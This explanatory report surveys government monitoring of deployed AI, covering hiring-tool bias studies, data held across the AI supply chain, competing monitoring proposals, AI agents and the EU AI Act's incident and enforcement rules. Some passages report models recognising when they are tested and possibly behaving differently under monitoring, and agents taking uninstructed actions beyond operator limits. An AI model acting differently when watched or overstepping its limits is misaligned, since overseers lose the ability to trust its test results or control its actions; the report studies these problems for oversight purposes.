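# Government oversight of AI systems in use: scope, institutions and international coordination

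## What government oversight of AI in use involves

In government oversight of AI in use, public authorities find out how artificial intelligence systems behave once people rely on them, and step in when the systems cause harm. An AI system is in use, or deployed, once an organisation puts it into at least partial operation, with real users or real decisions. Any measurement of the system, its use or its effects after that point is post-deployment monitoring. The systems range from driving software in cars to programs that score job applicants. Many of the newer ones use a general-purpose AI model, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their own products. Large language models, the text-producing models behind chatbots, are the best-known kind.

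In *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) observed that governments had mainly built ways to gather information about AI systems before their release, especially through evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it tends to behave. Evaluations remain useful, but they leave many questions unanswered.

### What testing before release cannot settle

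The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which over 100 experts helped to prepare, uses the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between a model's test results and its behaviour in real use. It describes an experiment in which researchers retrained language models to sound warmer. The warmer models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their scores on standard tests hardly changed. According to *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI website, even governments that regulate AI in quite different ways are beginning to agree that the gap exists.

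One source of the gap is that language models often give different answers to the same question. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) had two OpenAI models score the same 572 CVs seven times with identical instructions. They averaged the seven scores to get a reference shortlist of five for each pool of candidates. In a single run, an average of 18% of the shortlisted candidates fell off the list with GPT-6.1 Sol and 30% with GPT-6 Luna, partly because the models scored coarsely and produced ties at the cut-off. This instability also makes it harder to test for discrimination. Adding a name, or stating a gender, ethnicity or origin, changed the shortlists about as much as a plain rerun did, so one run cannot separate bias from noise. By contrast, Laya, a model that picks from fixed options and writes no text, gave the same results each time.

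Context matters at least as much. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) first gave leading models simple hiring tests and told them not to discriminate. The models treated applicants of different race and sex almost alike. But when the tests included details a real employer might add, such as the company's name, a passage about its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black over White and female over male candidates. A tester who used only the simple version would have passed all of these models. Karvonen and Marks reduced the gaps to below 2.5% by altering the models' internal workings, but a company that rents a closed model over the internet has no access to those.

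The model underneath a product can also change. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, showed fourteen models some 24,000 pairs of invented candidates, identical except for names typical of Black or White Americans, and asked whether to interview them, yes or no. The only model from 2023 favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points. None of the thirteen later models did; most favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap. Commercial hiring software asks for more than a one-word answer, so the sizes of these gaps are a poor guide to bias in any particular product. The change of direction matters for oversight because a supplier that replaces one model with another may introduce a different bias, which a test of the old model will not detect.

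Products also contain more than a model. Stein and colleagues point out that connecting a model to other tools can extend its abilities in ways that are hard to predict. The computers it runs on also make a difference. *Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 internet services offering the same open model, gpt-oss-120B, and found that their scores differed by up to 4.8 points for overall quality and 9.5 points on a competition mathematics test. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, found that services offering nominally the same model differed in speed, error handling and how much text they accepted at once, but did not compare the quality of the answers.

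A model may also recognise that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models 746 records of conversations and tasks, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. A model's score is the probability that it rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each of the three commercial families the newest model scored highest. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) replicated the finding across 37 open models, which anyone can download.

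The evidence is mixed on whether models that recognise a test behave differently as a result. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models that remarked on being in a test behaved much as they otherwise would. It also cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give any assessment of a model's alignment (roughly, whether it pursues the goals its developers intend) because the model appeared to have recognised the evaluation. Even without proof of deception, an authority will find it hard to interpret a good result from a model that may have known it was in a test.

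### Who knows what about a hiring tool

Information about a system in use is spread across the organisations that supply and run it. Suppose a developer trains a language model. A host, usually a cloud company, runs the model on its servers and sells access. A software firm uses the model to build a hiring tool, an employer buys the tool, and someone applies for a job. The developer and the software firm are both providers, because each supplies something under its own name. The employer is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work. One company may fill several roles, as OpenAI does by developing, hosting and selling ChatGPT. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes other intermediaries that may operate between these organisations, such as firms that adapt or monitor models for others.

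Stein and colleagues sort information by who in this chain holds it. For the hiring tool, their scheme works out roughly like this:

| Party | Holds | Usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training data, internal test results, known safety problems | Knowledge of which employers use the model, when another company hosts it |
| Host | Volume of use, customer accounts and, if it keeps them, the CVs sent in and scores sent back | Knowledge of who got an interview |
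| Hiring-tool firm | Its instructions to the model, the scoring scheme, the model version | The training data and many of the final decisions |
| Employer | Applications, interviews, hires, and how closely recruiters follow the scores | An explanation of how the model reached a score |
| Applicant | Their own CV and the outcome | Everyone else's outcomes, and perhaps the knowledge that software scored them |

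A firm that builds a hiring tool chooses how much of the decision to leave to the model, and outsiders rarely see that choice. As *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) explains, the model alone decides the shortlist if the tool returns only pass or fail, whereas a person makes the final decision if the tool marks each qualification against a rubric. Two employers could therefore truthfully tell an inspector that they use the same model, even though one lets it decide who is shortlisted and the other does not.

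The records a host keeps depend on its contracts, which change quickly. Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs Bedrock, a service through which companies rent models from many developers. According to AWS's *Data protection*, those developers have no access to Bedrock's logs or to customers' prompts and outputs. However, the settings in AWS's *Data retention* range from storing nothing to storing data and sharing them with the developer, and customers must accept sharing to use certain models. In June 2026 Anthropic began requiring that prompts and outputs of its Claude Fable 5 model be kept for at least 30 days on every cloud platform. By September it was retreating after complaints from corporate customers, as Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. Under the terms in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, eligible customers can have nothing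 stored until 31 December 2026. After that, AWS keeps their traffic for up to 30 days for automated checks and does not pass it to the developer. An investigator who arrived two months after a rejection would therefore probably find no records at such a host.

If the hiring-tool firm instead downloads an open model and runs it on its own machines, there is no separate host to ask for data. Stein and colleagues expect this to make large-scale data collection difficult.

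By default, a government knows little about AI systems in use beyond what is public: developers' documentation, news reports, court filings, and the findings of researchers and campaigners. Few records showed who supplies whom in the AI industry, so *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, 2026) built a public dataset of these links. Lawsuits sometimes make more information public. Gao and colleagues mention one against Workday, which makes hiring software. In June 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that the company must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers.

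Discrimination can go undetected when the evidence is split between companies. Suppose a new version of the model behind a hiring tool starts giving older applicants lower scores at forty firms. Each applicant sees only their own rejection, and each employer sees only a somewhat younger shortlist. To find the cause, someone must combine the employers' outcomes with the tool firm's scores and the date the model changed. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a US government study by Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), lists obstacles to such sharing: logs may contain personal data that companies cannot lawfully pass on without consent, and privacy promises to business customers may also forbid it. Stein and colleagues add the commercial concern that figures on who uses AI for what would show competitors which markets to pursue next.

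### The instruments

Governments have several ways of getting at this information, and one or two of acting on it.

- Registration: a company enters its system in an official register, so that the authority knows it exists.
- Incident reports: a company notifies an authority that a system has caused, or nearly caused, a defined kind of harm.
- Requests for information: an authority formally demands documents or answers from a company.
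- Inspection and testing: officials examine a system and its records, or run tests of their own.
- Audits: an internal or outside reviewer checks a system's performance and effects, or a company's compliance with rules.
- Impact assessments: a provider or deployer sets out whom a system may affect and how, before or during its use.
- Statistical surveys: a public body asks firms or people about their use of AI and what has followed from it.
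- Orders to correct or withdraw: an authority obliges a company to repair a system or stop supplying it.

Older industries offer some evidence on how well such instruments work. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration monitors medicines after approval and can add a warning or take a product off the market. Stein and colleagues, who reviewed several such precedents, found that incident reporting in healthcare works best when a report triggers a standard corrective step. Accident investigation boards sharply reduced transport deaths, though only in high-income countries. The comparison with AI is limited because a supplier can replace the model behind a hiring tool overnight, whereas a medicine's formula stays the same. AI incidents can also be harder to notice than plane crashes, since a rejected job applicant may not know there is an incident to report.

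A request for information works only if officials know enough to ask for the right thing. Voluntary arrangements are less burdensome and quicker, but they depend on companies' goodwill, and the companies that share most may not be typical. Making companies share information usually takes legislation, such as Britain's Digital Economy Act 2017, which lets the Office for National Statistics require businesses to supply data for its surveys.

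### The institutions

Sector regulators oversee one field, such as medicines, banking, road vehicles or employment, whether or not AI is involved. Their advantage is knowing the setting. Participants in the workshops behind Rao and colleagues' study stressed how much monitoring depends on the particular use, and an employment regulator can judge a shortlist unlawful largely regardless of whether a person or a program drew it up. But the model that ranks job applicants may also be used in a bank and a hospital, where different regulators would deal with a fault in it. *Post-Deployment Regulatory Oversight for General-Purpose Large Language Models* therefore argues for supplementing the work of American sector regulators with oversight of general-purpose models, possibly through a new agency.

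General authorities for AI or product safety work across sectors. They include market surveillance authorities, national bodies that check products already on sale or in use and can order a company to correct or withdraw them. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, relies heavily on these bodies. General authorities can oversee a product in any sector where customers use it, but they are less likely to have specialist knowledge of that sector, such as what makes a shortlist for a nursing job fair.

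AI institutes test advanced models and study their risks, but they usually have no power to impose penalties. Examples include the UK AI Security Institute, whose staff helped write *EvalDetectBench*, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which produced the study by Rao and colleagues. Both got early access to models through voluntary agreements with leading developers. Those agreements covered testing before release, and Stein and colleagues proposed extending them to data from actual use. An institute may well understand a model better than any regulator does, but if it finds a fault, it has to persuade the developer to act or find an authority that can. Statistical offices differ from these bodies in that they collect data and have no supervisory role.

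Four questions help in comparing arrangements this varied. Do officials monitor the model, the product built on it, the organisation using it, or the effects on people? Which institution does the monitoring? What information and powers does it have, including the power to compel a company that refuses to cooperate? What results has the oversight had? The last question is usually the hardest to answer, because a rise in incident reports can mean more harm or better reporting, and a year without fines can mean that companies obeyed the rules or that nobody checked.

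## Two proposals on what governments should monitor

A government that wants to monitor AI in use has to decide whether to look only at the system itself or also at what happens around it. For example, officials overseeing a chatbot that answers the public's questions about disability benefit could check only that it gives correct answers and stays online. They could also track how many benefits offices have adopted it, who has stopped phoning, and whether fewer people now claim. Stein and colleagues argued for the wider approach in their 2024 position paper. Rao and colleagues took the narrower one in their study, which NIST, the US standards agency, published in March 2026 as AI 800-4.

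### Linking use to harm

Stein and colleagues sort the information governments need into three kinds. Model integration and use covers which companies build on a model and which industries and regions adopt it. Application use covers what people do with the finished product, which officials can learn from activity logs, user feedback or field tests. Impacts and incidents covers accidents and near misses, as well as slower effects on society, which may appear in surveys of affected people or in figures on jobs and incomes.

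Officials can learn little from any one kind of record, so the paper's main demand is that governments link them. Suppose two benefits offices each receive 40 complaints in a month about wrong advice from the chatbot. If usage records show that the chatbot held 1,000 conversations at one office and 20,000 at the other, the complaint rates are 4% and 0.2%. If integration records then show that the office with the higher rate runs an older version of the model, officials can investigate whether the version is the cause. The rate could also be higher because that office makes complaining easier or serves people with more complicated claims.

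Stein and colleagues also want governments to use their findings to choose remedies. An authority could, for instance, work out which safeguard to add by combining incident reports with records of a model's reasoning. Usage data might show that many employers screen CVs with the same few systems. Correcting a single employer's practice would then not help much, because an applicant wrongly marked down there would probably be marked down elsewhere too.

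The paper lists nine data points that governments could start requesting from companies. Five of them show the range:

| Data point | What officials could learn | Drawback | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use by industry | Whether a critical sector relies too heavily on AI or on one supplier | Competitors could see which markets remain open | The US Census Bureau surveys firms about their AI use |
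| Minutes of downtime a month | How to limit the harm from outages as reliance grows | Competition already pushes hosts to stay online | Britain's Financial Conduct Authority monitors the uptime of payment firms |
| Use of tools, such as a web browser, in an application | How far AI could act on its own | Companies may treat the details as proprietary | None, since this is specific to AI |
| Anonymised chat logs, with users' consent | Whether models flatter users, or users rely on them too much | Privacy, and people who agree to share may be untypical | Britain's Office for National Statistics receives anonymised payment data |
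| Requests refused and accounts closed for misuse | How much misuse occurs and whether safeguards work | Companies may look less hard for misuse, and attackers may learn from the figures | The EU's Digital Services Act makes platforms disclose moderation decisions |

The precedents are good evidence that authorities can obtain such data, but weaker evidence that the data led to better decisions. Stein and colleagues call their list preliminary and recommend that authorities request a data point, analyse it, and use the results to decide what to request next. A government could start more cheaply by collecting reports of AI harm from public sources. Later it could add an ombudsman to hear citizens' complaints, or require companies to report major incidents.

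Little of this linking had happened by 2026. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) adopted the same three categories but found that companies still disclosed little, and that what they did disclose was mostly voluntary. Anthropic and OpenAI, among others, had published broad anonymised figures on how people use their models. Ziosi and colleagues listed how to connect such figures systematically with real-world effects as an unsolved problem.

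### Measuring the system itself

To record what people who monitor AI find difficult, Rao and colleagues held three workshops in April and May 2025, attended by 33 federal officials, 26 invited outside experts and 157 participants from NIST's AI Consortium. (These figures add up to 216, but elsewhere they give a total of over 250, including about 200 outside experts.) They also searched 87 papers for real cases and methods of measurement, and sorted statements from the workshops and papers by theme. They used three commercial language models to help with an early draft of the categories, which staff revised after hearing from participants.

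Six categories of monitoring came out of this. For the benefits chatbot they might look as follows:

- Functionality: does the system still work as intended? Testers might find that its answers have gone stale since the benefit rules changed.
- Operations: does the service stay steady? Engineers would track response times and outages.
- Human factors: how do people and the system affect each other? The chatbot might confirm a claimant's mistaken belief instead of correcting it.
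- Security: is it open to attack or misuse? A hostile user might extract other people's details.
- Compliance: does it meet laws, standards and terms of use? An office might be using it for decisions that the model supplier's policy forbids.
- Large-scale impacts: does it have properties with wide effects on people? Its mistakes might fall mainly on one group of claimants.

Participants said the field had few settled methods and lacked trusted standards for what to measure. A measure that suits one use may be worthless for another. To check whether answers are right, testers need a reference set of correct ones, which is often late, expensive or nonexistent. Logs are scattered across different machines, and users tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. Employees also put work questions to chatbots through personal accounts, which their employer cannot see. Some systems may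 behave differently when they detect monitoring, a problem that also affects tests before release.

Companies may also have little reason to look for problems. Participants noted that nobody rewards a company for reporting an incident, and that suppliers won't build monitoring until customers want it. They also described compliance problems that are especially relevant to a government that plans to rely on companies' own accounts. Many organisations, they said, do not check for breaches of their terms of service, even though a customer can retrain some models to produce child sexual abuse material. The rules also keep changing and differ from country to country. One participant asked how anyone could trust internal compliance monitoring when compliance failures are so common.

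These findings are practitioners' accounts of what they find hard. Rao and colleagues did not measure how often monitoring fails or compare methods to see which works. More than half of the participants at the largest workshop described themselves as academic researchers, so the list may reflect researchers' concerns more than those of staff who run a chatbot. The 2024 paper was one of the five sources that started the study's literature search, and Stein reviewed a draft of the study, so where the two documents agree, they are not fully independent evidence.

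### What the narrower scope leaves out

The two proposals differ on where monitoring should stop. Rao and colleagues cover the AI system and the components that interact with it directly. To keep the subject manageable, they leave out indicators of how society is doing, broader economic trends, and the spread of AI models through the economy. Stein and colleagues consider the excluded data essential, because risks arise from real use and an authority cannot connect AI to its effects without information on both.

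The restriction causes trouble in the study's sixth category, large-scale impacts. Rao and colleagues define this category as measuring properties of the system, but the questions participants raised were mostly about people, such as how to define an impact and how to notice that some groups suffer more harm than others. Papers in the literature review raise the same difficulty. One warns that chat records do not directly show AI's effects on society. Another asks how incident reports could capture a harm that affects thousands of people but may be invisible in any single case. Participants envied finance, which has well-developed indicators of harm. Governments could not answer these questions with better chatbot logs, because the evidence is what happens to people after the conversation ends.

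Suppose the supplier of the benefits chatbot changes the underlying model, and the chatbot starts telling people with part-time jobs that they cannot claim, although they can. An office that follows Rao and colleagues' categories should find this quickly, because it would ask the chatbot a fixed set of questions each week. It would then use the chatbot's logs to trace the wrong answers to the day of the change. An office that collects only Stein and colleagues' nine data points might wait for complaints, and few claimants complain about advice they have no reason to doubt. Rao and colleagues' narrower approach would also help more against an attacker trying to extract personal data. Either approach would detect an outage on the day before a deadline.

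Now suppose every answer is correct but so long and cautious that people who read poorly give up. Human-factors monitoring might show that many conversations end early, but not whether those people then phoned the office or never claimed at all. To find that out, the agency needs claim rates and a survey of eligible people, including those who never opened the chatbot. Stein and colleagues include this kind of evidence, while Rao and colleagues exclude it. Integration data would show, for example, that thirty local offices depend on the same model and would all suffer from the same fault.

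Claim rates are an imperfect measure too, because they also fall when the rules tighten or more people find work. One way to address this is to compare offices that introduced the chatbot at different times and see whether claims dropped after each introduction. That comparison requires diffusion data, meaning records of which office adopted what and when. Leaving out diffusion therefore removes one of the better ways to tell whether the system caused the change, as well as a chapter on economic trends.

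Rao and colleagues also leave many questions open within their own scope. Their participants had not settled who should monitor, who should repair a fault, how monitoring differs from an audit, or when an AI feature inside an ordinary product is too minor to monitor. They also disagreed about how often to measure, and one asked whether "continuous" means continuous. On security, at least, NIST (2026) has since endorsed constant monitoring and updating, supported by a mathematical proof that extends Gödel's reasoning about incompleteness to AI. But after another workshop in May 2026, with more than 400 participants, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed the division of duties between developers, deployers and users as future work.

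### Objections and replies

Monitoring chatbots raises privacy concerns because people tell them private things, and users of a benefits chatbot will mention illness, debt and family trouble. Stein and colleagues reply that most of the data points they propose are totals and contain no conversations. Where researchers need conversations, users can donate them, or software can analyse them and release only a summary. Developers already scan their customers' use for abuse, mostly by machine. This reply is convincing for totals but less so for logs. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from data that companies had aggregated or stripped of names. One paper in Rao and colleagues' review points out that even the times and details of someone's activity can identify them. Removing that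 information also limits what an investigator can learn.

Trade secrets raise a different problem because the public gains something from their disclosure. Stein and colleagues argue that publishing a limited amount of usage data could encourage useful competition. They worry more about too much secrecy. In other industries, conflicts arose between commercial interests and public safety when governments promised companies full confidentiality for monitoring data. An authority can collect figures without publishing all of them, but someone outside the authority and the company should probably be able to see enough to judge whether the oversight works.

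Companies could fund the monitoring themselves, but Stein and colleagues note that industry-funded monitoring can be of low quality without the right incentives, while independent reviewers need both money and access. Their advice to begin with public sources keeps the first step cheap, but later steps will cost more. Participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops expected high costs wherever people must check results or an AI system works through long tasks, and one complained that even studies exempt from full ethical review wait months for approval. Automation helps only in part. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

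Incident data can also help attackers if it describes in detail how someone defeated a safeguard, so Stein and colleagues want authorities to coordinate who receives which information. Controlled sharing would not fix the other weakness they identify in misuse statistics, which is that companies can report better numbers when they find less misuse. To rely on these statistics, an authority would need some way to check how thoroughly the company looked for misuse.

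Open models, also called open-weight models, are the most difficult case. A workshop participant called them "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". Stein and colleagues answer that many organisations run open models on rented cloud servers, where a host still processes the usage data. Monitoring is hardest when people use their own hardware. Watermarks, hidden patterns that mark a model's output, might help to trace some of that use, but a determined user can easily remove them from text. Officials can still study effects, because a drop in benefit claims will appear in the statistics whoever hosts the model, though they may not be able to tell which model was responsible. Even so, open models are a good practical reason to look beyond the system, as there may be no system records to inspect.

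### AI agents

An AI agent carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, using tools such as a web browser or a payment service. What it can do depends heavily on those tools and on the permissions its user grants, so it is hard to define what counts as part of the system. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. An improved version did much better than the original in Anthropic's offices, but at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Even an accurate report on the trial at Anthropic would have been of little use to the newspaper.

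Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that regulators need ongoing information about how agents behave, whereas the EU AI Act relies largely on reports made before release. They also find that companies that make tools for agents often fall outside the Act's main categories, so nobody may be obliged to supply the most relevant information.

One response is to monitor the tools that AI agents use. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, found a public source of data on tool use, which was one of the data points on the 2024 list. Many developers publish tools for agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. Stein, by then at the UK AI Security Institute, gathered 177,436 of these tools from public repositories and used a language model to sort them by whether they read data, analyse it or take action, such as sending an email. Human experts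 agreed with the sorting 81% of the time. Between November 2024 and February 2026, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads. The number of published packages with tools for making payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

The Institute developed this monitor with the Bank of England, and no company had to hand over anything. Stein sees it as an early warning that can help an authority decide whom to interview or which usage data to request. The monitor is rough because download figures existed for only about a fifth of the packages, they count installations rather than use, and companies' private tools are missing. General tools are also becoming more popular, and knowing that an agent uses a browser tool does not show whether it is booking a train or buying cryptocurrency. If agents come to write their own tools as they need them, the method will stop working.

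Someone investigating a particular failure needs records of what the agent did. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends logs of the whole chain of actions and a separate identity for every running copy of an agent, so that investigators can tell otherwise identical copies apart.

The law does not yet guarantee such records. The EU AI Act requires logs for some systems, but as *Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out, neither the Act nor the main international standard for managing AI specifies what the log of an agent's session must contain. A company could keep the required logs and still be unable to reconstruct what went wrong. Older industries learn a great deal from near misses, but in AI these mostly go unrecorded. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting them.

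US guidance on agents has so far kept to the narrower scope. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the US standards, signals intelligence and cybersecurity agencies (NIST, NSA and CISA), sets out ten voluntary practices, including watching for unexpected activity, preserving evidence and notifying the government. It is mainly for companies that train or test advanced agents, though it may also apply to deployers. It defines a control incident as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach the operator's limits.

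Suppose thousands of claimants ask their agents to appeal a benefits decision, and the agents all file on the same morning and crash the office's website. Every agent did what its user asked, so no incident has occurred under that definition. Stein discusses such floods, on government websites and emergency phone lines, as a still mostly theoretical risk. To anticipate one, officials would need to know how many agents people use and what they use them for.

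## The EU AI Act's monitoring of high-risk systems

The European Union's AI Act requires monitoring after release for systems it classes as high-risk. These either serve a listed sensitive use, such as hiring, credit or public benefits, or act as a safety part of a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, gives CV-sorting software as an example. In the earlier example, a hiring tool's new model gives older applicants lower scores at forty firms. If those firms were in Ireland, Italy, Hungary and the Netherlands, the Act would apply to the tool's maker even if it were American. The marked-up law in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act covers any provider that puts a system on the EU market, wherever it is based.

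In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the core rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products. The hiring tool example therefore shows how the law should work from December 2027.

### The provider's monitoring plan

Article 72 requires the firm that sells the hiring tool to collect and analyse data on the tool's performance for as long as it is in use. The firm uses these data, which may come from employers or other sources, to check that the tool still meets the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy and human oversight. A sensible plan would compare the scores of different age groups every month and whenever the model changes. The firm would then see older applicants' scores fall in the week of the update, without waiting for a complaint.

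The firm can only do this if other companies cooperate. Article 25, as amended by the Omnibus, requires the firm and its suppliers, including the model's developer, to agree in writing what information and technical access the supplier will provide. A careful firm would use that agreement to get notice of model changes. The law requires less of employers. They must inform the provider "where relevant", but no article lists the hiring outcomes they have to send.

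The monitoring plan is part of the tool's technical documentation, which officials can demand but do not routinely receive. The original Act required the Commission to write a binding template for these plans. The Omnibus replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, because legislators wanted to give providers more flexibility. Officials comparing hiring tools may therefore have to read plans that are each organised differently.

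The scope of Article 72 is close to that of Rao and colleagues' proposal, the narrower of the two. It covers whether a system keeps meeting its requirements. A government would not learn from it how many employers use such tools or whether older people are finding it harder to get work.

### The employer's duties

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, such as an employer using a hiring tool, to follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, and monitor the tool on the basis of those instructions. This gives the provider a lot of influence over how closely employers monitor the tool. An employer has to compare shortlists by age every quarter if the instructions require it, but if they cover only technical errors, it could probably comply without ever noticing a skewed shortlist.

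Employers must also keep the tool's automatic logs for at least six months, to the extent that they control them. Article 19 puts the same duty on the provider. Many employers use hiring software over the internet and never hold its logs, so an investigator who found none at the cloud host could still request them from the provider.

An employer must tell applicants when a high-risk system is helping to decide about them. If the employer has reason to think that the system threatens people's health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, the employer must stop using it and inform the provider and the authority.

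Checking for bias requires data on applicants' personal characteristics, and EU data protection law tightly restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity, health and religion. The Act already let providers of high-risk systems use such data to look for bias, and the Omnibus extended this exception to deployers. An employer may use sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. It must delete the data afterwards and may not pass them to anyone else. The forty employers could therefore each test their own shortlists for ethnic bias and share the results, but they could not pool the underlying records with the tool firm, even though a small bias might be visible only in the pooled records. Age is not classed as sensitive data, so a fault that affects older applicants is easier to investigate than one that affects an ethnic minority.

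Some deployers must also assess the system's impact on fundamental rights before first using it. Article 27 requires them to describe how and how often they will use the system, which groups it may affect, what harm it could cause those groups, who will oversee it, and what happens if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. They must send the results to the market surveillance authority and update the assessment when circumstances change. The Omnibus lets them refer to a data protection assessment they have already done instead of repeating it.

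However, for hiring tools this duty falls only on public bodies and on private organisations that provide public services. (Banks that use AI to score people's creditworthiness and insurers that use it to price life or health cover also have this duty.) A city council that used a hiring tool to recruit clerks would have to file an assessment, but a supermarket chain would not, even if it used the tool to hire ten times as many people. Authorities will therefore learn little from the assessments about hiring in the private sector.

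### Reporting a serious incident

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where they happened. The Act counts an incident or malfunction as serious if it directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
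- serious harm to property or the environment

The European Commission's *Article 73* gives the deadlines, which run from the moment the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident:

| Incident | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Most serious incidents, including most breaches of fundamental rights | 15 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a "widespread infringement" affecting people in several countries | 2 days |

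These deadlines are maximums. Providers must report as soon as they establish that the system caused the incident, or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and they may send an incomplete report first.

Discrimination by a hiring tool would come under fundamental rights, but the law does not say how much discrimination is enough. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* would have companies report only breaches that significantly interfere with protected rights on a large scale. One of its examples is a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of ethnicity or gender. Lower scores for older people at forty firms would probably qualify too, since EU employment law also prohibits age discrimination, but a provider could argue that lower scores do not amount to exclusion. The draft is not entirely consistent, because it illustrates indirect harm with a single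 person who is refused a loan, which is not a large-scale breach. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act*, an academic article, also criticises the Act's vagueness about when an incident becomes serious.

The deadline is also uncertain. Because the tool affects people in four countries at once, the case might count as a widespread infringement, which would shorten the deadline from fifteen days to two. But the draft's examples of the collective interests that such an infringement harms (the environment, public health and democratic institutions) do not include fair hiring.

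A bigger difficulty is that the reporting period begins only when a company becomes aware of the incident. A company that never compares its tool's scores by age may break Article 72, but it will not miss a reporting deadline.

If an employer discovers the problem, it must immediately tell the provider, then the authority and any importer or distributor. Under the draft, "immediately" means within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within another 24 hours, the employer takes over the provider's reporting duties.

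After reporting, the provider has to investigate without delay, assess the risk and correct the fault. Until it has informed the authority, it must not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause. The draft lists software updates and changes to log files as alterations of this kind. For the hiring tool, the obvious repair is to go back to the previous model. The firm would not need permission to do so, but it should tell the authority first and keep the evidence.

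The Act required the Commission to issue guidance on serious AI incidents by 2 August 2025. According to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), the Commission published a draft on 26 September and accepted comments until 7 November. Several lists in the draft still ended in empty brackets.

### Investigating, correcting and withdrawing

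Within seven days of receiving an incident report, the authority must take appropriate measures under the EU's general law on product safety checks. It also informs the Commission and, if the incident concerns fundamental rights, the national bodies that protect those rights.

An authority can also open an investigation without a report. Anyone with grounds to think a company has broken the Act may complain to the authority, as the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* explains, and officials can monitor systems remotely. They can demand a provider's documentation and data sets. Article 74 also lets them see the source code, but only if they need it to judge whether the system complies and have found that the other evidence and tests are not enough. For the hiring tool, they would rarely need the code, because they could learn more from the scores, the applicants'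 ages and the date of the model update.

Article 79 requires officials to evaluate whether a system complies with the Act if they have sufficient reason to believe that it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. If they find a breach, they order the company to correct the system, withdraw it from the market or recall it, within 15 working days at most. If the company does not do enough, the authority can restrict or ban the system in its own country and must tell the Commission and the other member states. Unless one of them objects within three months, the measure counts as justified and the other countries act on it too. If there is an objection, the Commission decides. In the example, the Irish authority could start a process that removes the tool from all four countries, though a dispute could slow it down.

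Deciding whether a shortlist is discriminatory is more a job for an equality body than for a product inspector. Article 77 therefore gives bodies that protect fundamental rights access to the documents that companies create under the Act. Under the Omnibus, these bodies request the documents from the market surveillance authority, which must obtain them from the provider or deployer if it does not have them. The bodies keep any power they already had to ask companies directly. The new procedure gives equality bodies the help of an authority with technical powers, but also makes them depend on how quickly that authority works.

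If the same company made both a hiring tool and the model inside it, the Commission's AI Office would supervise that company, rather than national authorities. National authorities would remain responsible for supervising the employers that use the tool.

### Who the authorities are

Each member state must name at least one market surveillance authority and one notifying authority. Notifying authorities approve and oversee the organisations that certify some systems before sale. A country with several market surveillance authorities must choose one as its single point of contact for the public, other governments and the EU. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to make these appointments.

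*Enforcement of the AI Act*, a European Parliament briefing (Marcelin, 2026), reported that in March 2026 the Commission's list had contact points for only eight of the 27 member states. That figure is a poor measure of progress because it included three states whose decisions were listed as not yet final (Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain) and left out three whose national rules had already named a contact point (Denmark, Finland and Hungary).

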